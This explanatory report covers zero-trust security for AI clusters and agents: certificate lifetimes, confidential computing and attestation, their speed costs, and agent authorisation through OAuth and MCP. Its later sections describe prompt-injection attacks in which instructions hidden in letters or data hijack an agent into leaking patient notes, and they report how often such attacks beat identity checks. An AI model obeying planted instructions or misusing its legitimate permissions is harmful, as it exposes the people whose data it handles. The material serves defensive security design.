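A stolen credential that expires after thirty minutes may still give a thief enough time to copy a model. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore work best alongside a network rule that blocks outsiders from the storage service, or a limit on outgoing data.

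A connection can also outlast the certificate that opened it. Chandramouli and Butcher would usually let a connection last for the certificate's full lifetime, though operators can set the limit as low as 15 to 30 minutes. A thief who steals a new one-hour certificate and opens a connection just before the certificate expires could have access for nearly two hours. With a 15-minute limit on connections, the maximum falls to about 75 minutes.

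An intruder who stays on the machine doesn't need to steal the certificate. The hijacked job still has the right labels, so the node agent keeps renewing its identity. Expiry limits only how long an attacker can use a certificate taken from the machine. To remove the intruder, the operator has to stop the job and repair or isolate the machine.

Jobs may also need long-lived keys for outside services that don't accept SPIFFE identities. An egress gateway, a proxy on the route out of the cluster, can hold these keys and attach them to approved requests. An intruder in the job can still misuse the outside service through the gateway, but the job contains no key to steal.

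### The server that signs everything

Like the policy engine, the SPIRE server is a valuable target, because an attacker who steals its signing key can make a certificate for any program in its trust domain, and every proxy that relies on that authority will accept it. A perimeter has comparable targets, such as the console that manages its firewalls, but forged identities may be harder to notice because the attacker's requests appear in the logs under a legitimate program's name.

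Operators can limit what an attacker gains from a single theft by giving each tenant a separate trust domain with its own signing key. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend one mesh control plane per cluster, because clusters that share one could all fail together. They also describe a global control plane that keeps policy consistent and can shut down a cluster's own control plane if an attacker takes over the cluster completely. This helps contain an attack on one cluster but makes the global control plane the most valuable target.

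Failures are easier to plan for than theft. A short outage of the central server doesn't stop work, because the proxies already have their rules and the node agents have cached certificates. A longer outage does stop work as certificates begin to expire. If node agents replace each certificate halfway through its lifetime, every program's certificate has at least half its lifetime left when the server fails. This also helps a thief, because a stolen certificate then always has at least half its lifetime left too.

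| Certificate lifetime | Average time left for a thief | Longest server outage that every program survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 90 days | 67.5 days | 45 days |

A cluster with one-hour certificates needs a backup server that can take over within half an hour. A small team with nobody on call at night may be better off with 24-hour certificates, even though a thief could use a stolen one for longer.

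### Finding out which programs need to talk

Writing the rules is probably harder than enforcing them. Chandramouli and Butcher observe that organisations often don't know all the calls their services should be allowed to make. They suggest recording current calls and writing narrow rules from the record. If an intruder is already present, the record will include the intruder's calls, so someone has to review it first.

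The NSA also starts with an inventory. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the US defence department's 152 zero-trust activities into five phases. The first three contain the 91 activities needed for what the department calls target level:

- 14 activities to discover what data, programs, devices and users exist
- 36 to build a secure foundation
- 41 to begin integrating the main zero-trust products

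The 91 include both kinds of network segmentation. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*, the department plans to implement zero trust throughout by fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The NSA's phases are modular, so a smaller organisation could choose among them, but the length of the list supports the complaint that zero trust takes a lot of work.

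NIST's practice guide, published in final form in June 2025, shows why buying zero-trust products isn't enough. NIST and its partners built 19 example systems in a laboratory and found that products from different vendors often didn't exchange the information needed for good access decisions. In one system, Forescout's software could receive reports of unsafe devices from Microsoft's device manager but couldn't send its own reports back. Microsoft's login service might therefore admit a device that Forescout had already flagged.

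Several of NIST's systems had more than one decision point, each with its own rules and only some of the information about risks. NIST found that this made the policy hard to understand and manage as a whole. An attribute-based rule doesn't solve the problem if one product records which tenant owns a job, another records whether the job's machine is safe, and the two don't share that data.

Two of the early systems checked the user and the user's device but not the machine that held the data. On a shared AI cluster, the same gap could let a job send patient records to an impostor's storage server. Mutual TLS closes this gap by making the server prove its identity too. NIST's demonstrations included calls between services and between containers, but the project covered conventional office technology, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to combine products than of performance on a GPU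 cluster.

### What the checks cost in time

Chandramouli and Butcher don't measure the delay that led them to authenticate connections instead of individual calls. The relative slowdown depends on how many checks a task needs and how quickly it would otherwise finish. The following figures assume that each proxy adds one millisecond and can encrypt data at full speed. A real proxy may be faster or slower.

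Loading a 140-gigabyte model at 10 gigabytes per second takes 14 seconds. Two proxies on the route add 2 milliseconds to that, which nobody will notice. If a chatbot makes ten internal calls one after another before it replies, the proxies add 20 milliseconds. Many users would accept that delay, though a developer might try to combine some of the calls.

Training tolerates much less delay. GPUs working on the same model constantly exchange results, and a small exchange might take 0.1 milliseconds. Two proxies would lengthen that to 2.1 milliseconds, 21 times as long, and expensive GPUs would spend much of their time waiting.

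### Traffic that never reaches a proxy

Operators usually keep remote direct memory access (RDMA) and NVLink traffic away from proxies. With RDMA, a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without passing the data through either machine's operating system. A sidecar proxy intercepts traffic in the operating system, so it can't intercept these transfers or exchanges over NVLink. Such traffic fails Chandramouli and Butcher's requirement that nothing may bypass the proxies.

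An operator can instead check identity before the fast traffic begins. The scheduler confirms which tenant submitted the job and puts the job's GPUs in a partition that contains nothing else. The GPUs exchange data inside the partition without further checks. The switches and adapters enforce the partition's boundary at full speed, since they only have to compare a key or an address.

This is a reasonable compromise, but it brings back a small perimeter, and a compromised worker inside it could corrupt the results of every other worker in the job. The damage should stay with one tenant if the operator sets up the partition correctly and cleans the machines before the next tenant arrives. NVIDIA asks operators to wipe memory, return all firmware to a known good state and erase local drives between tenants.

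The arrangement also depends on the honesty of the company that runs the machines. On a rented cloud machine, the SPIRE server accepts a node agent because the provider vouches for its document, and the node agent accepts a job because the kernel reports the right labels. A dishonest provider that controls both the document and the kernel can obtain the hospital's certificate without breaking any encryption. The storage service's proxy would then log the provider's requests as the hospital's own.

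## The case for hardware proof instead of trust in the operator

Supporters of confidential computing want to base identity on the processor rather than the provider's word. The chip prevents anyone outside a program, including administrators, from accessing the program's memory, and it signs a record of the software it started. The hospital then depends more on the chip's maker than on the provider's staff, though the protection is weaker against someone who can attach equipment to the machine.

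### What the hardware shields

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system and the machine's operator. On current servers it is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter it (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). An administrator who copies that memory therefore gets only ciphertext.

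Most of a language model's computation runs on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper chips and kept it in the Blackwell generation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a protected region inside GPU memory, with hardware firewalls that block the host's access. Data is encrypted only when it leaves the GPU, not while it is in GPU memory.

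The CPU and GPU agree on a shared key before exchanging data. The GPU can't read a confidential VM's memory directly, so the CPU puts encrypted data in a shared staging area, called the bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), the Blackwell generation of GPUs encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, while the Hopper generation sends it unencrypted and only isolates the group of GPUs.

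Shielded memory is of little use if the operator has put spyware inside it. Secure boot blocks software that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets the software start but records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Each layer hashes the next, from firmware to operating system to application, and a remote party can later request the results.

### From a random number to a decrypted model

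That request is attestation. Suppose a company sells the hospital the use of a proprietary model. The encrypted weights are on the hospital's rented machine, and the decryption key is on the vendor's own key server. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, set out how a GPU attests itself, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the key is released. Together they give this sequence:

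1. The confidential VM starts, and its hardware and firmware record their measurements. The GPU derives a signing key from its own boot measurements. A permanent key inside the chip signs the public half.
2. A verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and its measurements, signed with the new key. The CPU produces a similar signed report about the VM.
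4. The verifier checks the signatures, follows the certificates back to the manufacturers, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of the GPU's.
5. The verifier looks up the expected values for that version of the GPU's driver and firmware and compares them with the report. It also compares the VM's measurements with values that the vendor approved earlier.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's key so that only this VM can read it, and sends it.
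7. The VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering requests.

The nonce stops the operator from replaying a report from before someone tampered with the machine. The comparison in step 5 matters as much as the signature, because a genuine GPU running old, flawed firmware also produces a valid signature. In step 6, the VM's report includes a temporary public key, which the key server uses to encrypt its reply so that the operator who relays it can't read it.

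A SPIRE server could require a report like this before it issues a certificate, rather than accept the provider's word alone about a machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, and so adds no delay to later requests. This also means that the original report would not reveal an attacker exploiting a bug in the VM an hour later.

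### Protecting the weights and the prompts together

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) applies the method to a model's owner, a user and a service provider who don't trust one another. A model can't run without its weights and the user's prompt in readable form, since methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. The proposed design therefore decrypts both only in a small program inside the enclave.

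That program is a generic loader with no secrets, so everyone can read its source code. The weights arrive encrypted, and the model owner's key server releases the decryption key after attestation. The user's device also checks the enclave's attestation report, then encrypts the prompt with a public key from that report. The model owner never sees the prompt, the user never sees the weights, and the provider sees neither. Because the loader is generic, its measurement doesn't identify the model it has loaded, so verifying the model requires separate evidence.

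NVIDIA's design for confidential containers also addresses the provider's concern that a tenant's code may be malicious. It runs each group of containers in a small VM with its own kernel, which protects the model from the host and the host from the tenant. A reference architecture from NVIDIA applies the idea to machines that the customer controls. Selling access through an API protects the vendor's model, and giving the customer open weights protects the customer's data, while confidential computing is meant to protect both. A hospital, for example, could run the vendor's model in its building without sending patient notes to the vendor. The vendor would then rely on the hardware to keep its weights from the hospital's administrators.

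The two-sided guarantee depends on who compiles the loader. The model owner could add a function that copies prompts, or the provider could add one that copies weights. Reading the source code can't rule this out, because the compiled program may differ from it. The strongest solution Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the loader, hash the result and compare the hash with the enclave's report. Without a reproducible build, they would have to analyse the compiled program or rely on a third party that has done so.

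The location of the key server matters for similar reasons:

- A cloud provider's key service is the easiest to use. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit its policy and decrypt the weights, and the provider itself may be able to bypass the policy.
- A server on the model owner's premises removes that risk, but the owner has to write the code that checks attestation reports, and mistakes there are easy to make.
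- A key service inside the enclave means that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this option, although it is hard to build on some current systems.

Someone has to maintain the key server's list of approved programs, wherever the server is. If a retired version with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

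Schambach and colleagues found that a Kubernetes administrator with full rights can use a standard command to open a shell inside a confidential VM and read data as the system's most powerful user. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent this, because the request arrives through the VM's own management software. Their system, EnclaveX, releases keys to the attested application rather than to the whole VM, and removes the kernel's functions for dumping memory. This matters to the hospital because a provider can truthfully advertise confidential VMs even if its staff can still get inside them.

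### Private AI clouds

Apple, Google and Meta have built consumer services on these methods, so that a phone can send a demanding request to a data centre whose staff can't read it. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024. In 2025, Meta launched Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google launched Private AI Compute. The services differ most in how much outsiders can inspect.

| Service | What the user's device checks | What outsiders can inspect |
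|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | That the server runs software Apple has approved | Compiled programs, source code for some security-critical parts, and servers in a research mode |
| Google Private AI Compute | A signed report from the server | A summary of an audit by NCC Group; by late 2025, no source code for the service |
| Meta Private Processing | A signed report from the server's confidential VM | Two detailed outside audits |

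At the end of 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, so researchers couldn't confirm that published source code matched the programs on the servers. The security firm Trail of Bits rated this a high-severity problem in Meta's service, because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. It also found that Meta's attestation reports contained no fresh random number from the user's device, so an attacker who had extracted a key from one server could have reused that server's old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this second flaw.

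In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. In addition to using confidential computing there, Apple holds that outsiders should be able to verify all the software, from firmware to applications, and it records every machine in the fleet in an append-only ledger. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two hardware roots of trust from independent vendors, so one compromised supplier should not be enough to fake a report.

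Apple promised to publish every compiled program and to let researchers work on live servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google have built an open-source version of the host software for the same purpose. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service was a preview, that Apple was still running its own servers in parallel, and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

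Apple still decides which software its devices accept. If it approved a program that copied prompts, phones would accept that program. Publishing the software makes such a program hard to hide, but only if someone outside Apple examines it. This is still much better than a privacy policy, which gives outsiders nothing to examine.

Apple and Meta also send requests through relays run by other companies. The relay removes the user's IP address before passing on the encrypted request, so whoever runs the server can't tell who sent it. An attacker who controls one server therefore can't direct a particular person's requests to it unless the relay's operator cooperates.

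Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced memory that persists on Google's servers and works across a user's devices. This is harder to secure than Apple's system, which requires servers to keep nothing after a request, because a service with lasting memory has to protect the stored data and its keys for as long as the user has an account.

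### How much slower is it?

Published measurements of confidential mode range from almost no slowdown to more than double the response time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of a rented cloud machine at Mozilla's Anonym. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared runs on a single server with confidential mode on and off.

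| Source | GPU and model | Load | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% fewer tokens a second |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17% fewer tokens a second |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch of 1 | 74% more time between tokens |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch of 64 | 35% more time between tokens |
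| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% fewer tokens a second |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 to 32 requests at once | Less than 1% either way |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 32 requests at once | About 3% fewer tokens a second |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% fewer tokens a second |

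Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed so that the rows are easier to compare. Wang and colleagues also ran their tests with secure boot off and do not claim that the configuration was secure. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its fourteen throughput measurements average about 96%.

The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. The delay comes from communication, and the largest part of it on a single GPU comes from small messages. Before each operation, the CPU has to send the GPU a command, and Asad and Grunseid found that one command on a B200 takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. This gives a simple estimate:

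added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

With Qwen3.5-9B running on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, each step needed about 185 commands, which added an estimated 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. The extra time stays roughly the same as the batch grows, while the step itself takes longer and produces more tokens, so the relative slowdown shrinks. This fits the H200 results, where the slowdown was half as large at a batch size of 64 as at a batch size of 1.

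Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. A second delay can occur after each step, when the CPU reads back the new token. This copy normally runs in the background, but in confidential mode it can block the program that schedules the next step, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes the wait. These two changes explain most of the difference between the 39% and 1% figures in the table, so a customer should ask which serving software a provider uses before asking which chip.

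Verma and Drean found the same gap between adapted and unadapted software on a single B300. Their company, Tinfoil, runs every model it serves in an enclave, so it has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. Confidential mode added as little as 1% to the time between tokens when the software was adapted to it. With unadapted vLLM, it added about 30% under heavy load and over 100% with few requests at a time.

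The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduces NVLink's bandwidth on a B200 by roughly 10 to 18%, and the effect on users depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange the most while processing the prompt. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, throughput fell 14.4% with 256-token replies but only 1.1% with 2,048-token replies. A service that classifies documents in a few words would therefore lose a larger share of its throughput than one that writes reports.

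During training, GPUs constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10 to 13% from confidential mode on eight B200s, or 24% with a lower-precision number format, and Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 18 to 32% on eight H200s or B300s. All these tests used one server, and the overhead may be much higher across servers. Confidential mode on this hardware blocks the direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory that large clusters rely on, so the data has to pass through the CPU at each end. NVIDIA has since moved on to a third generation and promises, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, performance comparable to that of unencrypted models, but none of these tests covers the new generation.

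### What a working enclave still exposes

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the provider carries the enclave's messages and can see when the hospital sends a request and how many bytes come back. A burst of long requests at three in the morning may reveal a busy emergency department. A relay hides who sent a request but not its size. Padding every message to a standard length would hide the size too, but it would use more bandwidth. NVIDIA's design also doesn't protect connections between applications, so the hospital has to encrypt those itself, for example with mutual TLS.

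The provider can also stop the service by refusing to start the VM, switching it off or disconnecting it, and memory encryption can't prevent that. For a hospital that uses the model in urgent care, an outage may do more harm than a leak, so adding another provider would help more than adding an enclave.

Bugs are a larger problem, because a flawed program still has a valid hash. Anyone who controls the host can send the enclave malformed data to try to trigger one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every library the loader doesn't need. Apple assumes that some bugs will remain. In its design, a separate process reads each request first, the shared inference software restarts after a short time, and the keys stay in another confidential VM that receives no outside input. An attacker who exploited a bug in the first process would still face several barriers.

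An enclave also doesn't prevent disclosures that its program is designed to make. AI companies look for misuse in their customers' conversations, and a program that passes suspicious ones to human reviewers can still attest correctly. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation can support such safeguards without making routine human access the default. In principle, auditors could read the rule for what gets passed on, and the company couldn't widen it without changing the program's hash. Users would still have to decide whether the rule was narrow enough. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

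The same limit applies to a hijacked agent. If the hospital runs it in an enclave and lets it send e-mail, it could still send patient notes to a stranger. The memory would stay encrypted, and the attestation report would show exactly the software the hospital had approved.

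## The case for limiting agents by task as well as identity

Limits on behaviour guard against hijacked agents, which certificates and enclaves do not stop. Engineers who favour these limits still need identity checks, because a limit has to apply to a particular agent working for a particular person. They therefore start by giving each agent its own identity.

### A login that isn't the user's

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it the user's password. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that this has become common and advise against it in every context. If the hospital's agent logs in as a doctor, the records system can't record which of them opened a file, and the agent can open everything the doctor can. A long-lived API key, a string that a program sends to a service as proof of permission, is little better. It doesn't prove who is using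 it, it gives broad access to the service, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs.

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. A workload identity can show which agent is calling, but not whose request it is carrying out. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one application act for a user in another, can supply that information. The user signs in to an authorisation server, which gives the agent an access token, so the agent never sees the user's password. The token can specify the user, the agent, the service that should accept it (its audience), the permitted actions (its scopes) and an expiry time.

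Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it, but an extension called DPoP requires the caller to prove with each request that it also holds a private key.

### Permission to use a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server in this protocol offers an agent functions such as searching records or sending a message. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent gets permission to call one. It belongs to the revision of 28 July, which was still current in September according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). In outline:

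1. The agent's client program calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the client to the right authorisation server. The reply should also name the scopes that the request needs, such as permission to read files.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser and names the tool server it wants to use.
3. The user signs in and approves. The browser brings back a one-time code, and the client exchanges it for a token. The client also has to present a secret that it created before step 2, so an eavesdropper can't redeem the code.
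4. The client sends the token with every request. The tool server checks that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this tool server.

A tool server must reject tokens meant for any other service, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. Otherwise an attacker who broke into the hospital's calendar server could collect doctors' tokens there and use them to open patient records. According to the protocol's security considerations (2026), this protection works only if the authorisation server can tie each token to the service it is meant for. The July revision also removed sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so each request now carries the details that the two sides used to exchange once at the start.

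Authorisation is still optional in MCP, and the rules for it cover only tool servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from the machine's settings. The rules therefore leave out many of the agents that most worry Fisher and Galluzzo, which run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account.

Permissions can also accumulate. When an agent needs a scope it lacks, the tool server names the missing scope and the client asks for a new token. The protocol recommends that the client ask for the old scopes along with the new one, so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation says this helps with long tasks. But an agent that needed to change a single file may keep permission to change files for the rest of the task, and renewing its token won't remove that permission.

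### From a doctor's question to a database

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent whether a patient's blood pressure improved last month. The agent gives the job to a sub-agent, which calls a records server, which queries a database. Each program should get only the permissions that survive three tests:

permission = what the doctor may do ∩ what this program may do ∩ what this step needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on all three lists. With invented scopes and times, the chain could use these tokens:

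| Holder | Acts for | Accepted by | Allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Doctor | Records server | Reading the records of the doctor's ward | 30 minutes |
| Sub-agent | Doctor, through the agent | Records server | Reading one patient's blood pressure | 5 minutes |
| Records server | Doctor, through both agents | Database | Reading one patient's blood pressure | 1 minute |

The agent gets its token when the doctor signs in. It starts the sub-agent under a separate identity and asks the authorisation server to exchange its own token for a narrower one. The records server can't forward the sub-agent's token to the database, so it exchanges that token for a new one. The database can then trace the request to this doctor, and its log can record every program in between. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can read one patient's blood pressure for five minutes, whereas an attacker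 with the doctor's password could read everything the doctor can until someone changed the password.

MCP covers only the calls to the records server. For the rest of the chain, Fisher and Galluzzo suggest transaction tokens, a draft specification that would pass the user's authority from one program to the next and narrow it on the way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites a separate draft on agent authentication and labels it a work in progress, not a standard of the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Until such drafts are finalised, an organisation has to build the later exchanges itself.

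### A service that lends out its authority

The chain breaks if the records server skips the last exchange and queries the database through its own account. That account can read every patient's record, because the server handles requests from every ward. A hijacked sub-agent could request the record of a patient on another ward, and the database would return it because the server's account has access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Both programs are genuine, but nothing has checked whether the doctor was allowed to make the request.

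In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a case in which one simulated organisation's agent asked another's to mark a student as graduated. The second agent had permission to write to its own database, and in a run without defences it saved the change. Nguyen and Husain then added a rule that a request from another organisation may read records but never write them, and the system refused the change when the agent tried to save it. The share of these attacks that failed rose from 15% with no defence to 71% with all the checks on. Nguyen and Husain say the rest succeeded because the rule applies only when the agent calls one particular function for writing.

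### What NIST has done so far

NIST has not yet published guidelines for agent identity. It began with a concept paper made up largely of questions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues released on 5 February 2026. They ask what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

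The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of them and opened an online resource hub, where it takes comments on a rolling basis. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still describes a demonstration project as yet to be planned, with a draft description to come. Fisher and Galluzzo, whose post draws on the responses, advise using existing standards for now, since SPIFFE and OAuth already support short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for a single service.

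### Agyn: secrets the model never holds

An attacker may be able to talk a model into revealing a token or key held in an agent's working memory. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps credentials out of the model's reach. When a user writes to an agent, the platform starts a new instance for that user and task and issues it an X.509 certificate. If the instance is idle for five minutes (the default limit), the platform stops it and deletes its network identity. Attribute-based rules restrict each agent to the services it needs.

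The agent and its tool servers run in separate containers, each with its own files and processes. Agyn puts a secret only into the container that needs it, usually a tool server's. If the hospital's agent has to query a laboratory's database, it sends the query to a tool server that holds the laboratory's key. As with an egress gateway, a hijacked agent has no key to reveal but can still misuse the database through the tool server.

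Agyn also keeps an agent's files and conversation when it deletes the identity, so the next instance can resume the work. But an instruction an attacker planted in those files could also survive, and the new instance would read it under a fresh certificate.

Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, compare five platforms on seven features they chose and find that only Agyn has all seven. A dash in their table can mean either partial or unknown support. The comparison is useful as a description of Agyn, but they report no attack tests, so it doesn't show how well the platform resists an attack.

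### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checking another organisation's agent

A certificate shows which organisation an agent belongs to, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its tools and its system prompt (its developer's standing instructions). Someone can change any of these while the certificate stays the same. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation runs a certificate authority that can record an agent's approved model and tools, and a hash of its system prompt, in the agent's identity token. The agent must then send a signed report of what it is currently running with every request, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

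The full design has five parts. The first checks the agent's key, the second its certificate, and the third its model, tools and prompt. The fourth checks every database read and write against a policy. The fifth is a signed log of each allowed action, in which every entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can edit an old entry unnoticed. The organisations exchange public keys with no authority above them, and each can stop accepting a partner's certificates.

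Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handled work such as admissions and financial aid, but ran attacks in only two of the organisations. They tried 14 kinds of attack, each about 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions. The table gives the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack | No defence | All blocking checks | What made the difference |
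|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | Key |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Certificate |
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% | Check of the model |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Check of the prompt |
| Old transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% | Nothing, but the log flags it |
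| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% | Nothing |
| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% | |

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with them as without, 92% of the time against 91%.

The average depends on which attacks are on the list. Most of the gain comes from attacks on credentials or configuration, which a program can detect by comparing two values, so a list with more hidden instructions would have produced a lower average. For three of the 14 attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some results from how the checks work instead of running the attacks. For the other 11, which they ran throughout, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Five models judged whether each attack had failed, and four of them were also under test.

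The part of the design that matters most between organisations is still untested. The simulation ran as a single process and checked an agent's configuration once, by simple comparison, when a request entered the system. Nguyen and Husain released a separate package that includes signed reports from the caller. The machine that runs the agent produces these reports, so a dishonest operator could fake them unless the machine also had hardware attestation.

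### Why a hijacked agent passes

The main reason to limit agents by task is the last attack in the table, instructions hidden in data. Nguyen and Husain found that it worked about as often after they added checks on the agent's key, certificate, model, tools and prompt. They had expected this, because none of the checks addresses that attack. Its success depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted it, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current models, but the checks would pass a hijacked agent whatever model it ran.

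*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents on shared research clusters should be limited by task as well as identity. A language model receives its instructions and its data as text and doesn't reliably keep them apart. The hospital's agent may therefore follow instructions planted in a letter, using its user's permissions. On many clusters, those permissions cover every project the user works on, so an agent analysing one project's data can also open the others.

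The agent also has an approved way to send data out, because it has to send text to its language model, often at an outside company, over an encrypted connection that the firewall allows. This looks like normal traffic to a normal address on a network monitor. Li and colleagues conclude that defenders check identity but not intent, and Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing legitimate permissions.

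Narrower permissions prevent many leaks. An agent that can open only one project's folder can't leak the others. But narrow permissions can't separate legitimate use of a permission from misuse. An agent that summarises patient notes must read them and send text to its model. A hijacked agent does the same two things, perhaps with more notes or for a different purpose. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know what the task requires.

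### Least agency

Least privilege restricts what a person or program can access. Least agency, a term from the security organisation OWASP, also restricts what an agent can do with that access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* defines it as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of anonymous notes on Anthropic's guide, gives the examples of a database tool that can only read and an e-mail summariser that cannot send or delete e-mails. Least agency may also limit how often an agent uses a tool.

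Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who names three things that an agent shouldn't combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The hospital's agent has all three if it reads patient notes, opens letters from outside and sends e-mail. Removing any one prevents the leak even if nobody detects the planted instruction. The hospital could let one agent read the letters and another read the notes, but the separation fails if the first agent passes the text of a letter to the second.

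Another common limit is to have a person approve each risky step. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, as attackers have shown by flooding users with login prompts. An agent that can ask its user questions might also ask for a password. Approval works better for a few serious actions, such as deleting a dataset, than for every new file.

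### Impossible or merely tedious

The main test in Anthropic's May 2026 guide to zero trust for agents is whether a security measure makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. A human intruder may give up after a hundred failures, but an AI agent can easily keep trying. According to the anonymous notes, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message fail the test, while keys locked in hardware, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path pass it.

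The average cost of a successful attack shows where the test is useful. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying pays c/p on average for a success. At 5 cents an attempt and one chance in 10,000, that is $500. A measure that makes success ten times less likely raises the cost to $5,000, which may protect a student project but not a valuable model. If p is zero, the attack fails however much the attacker spends. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, objects that attackers' AI use isn't free but accepts the test as close enough for now. The objection matters most for low-value targets.

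The test misjudges some measures because how long an attack takes matters as much as whether it is possible in principle. A limit on outgoing data fails the test because it only slows a thief down, yet a tight limit can make copying a large model take decades. An expiring token passes, though a thief may copy the model before the token expires.

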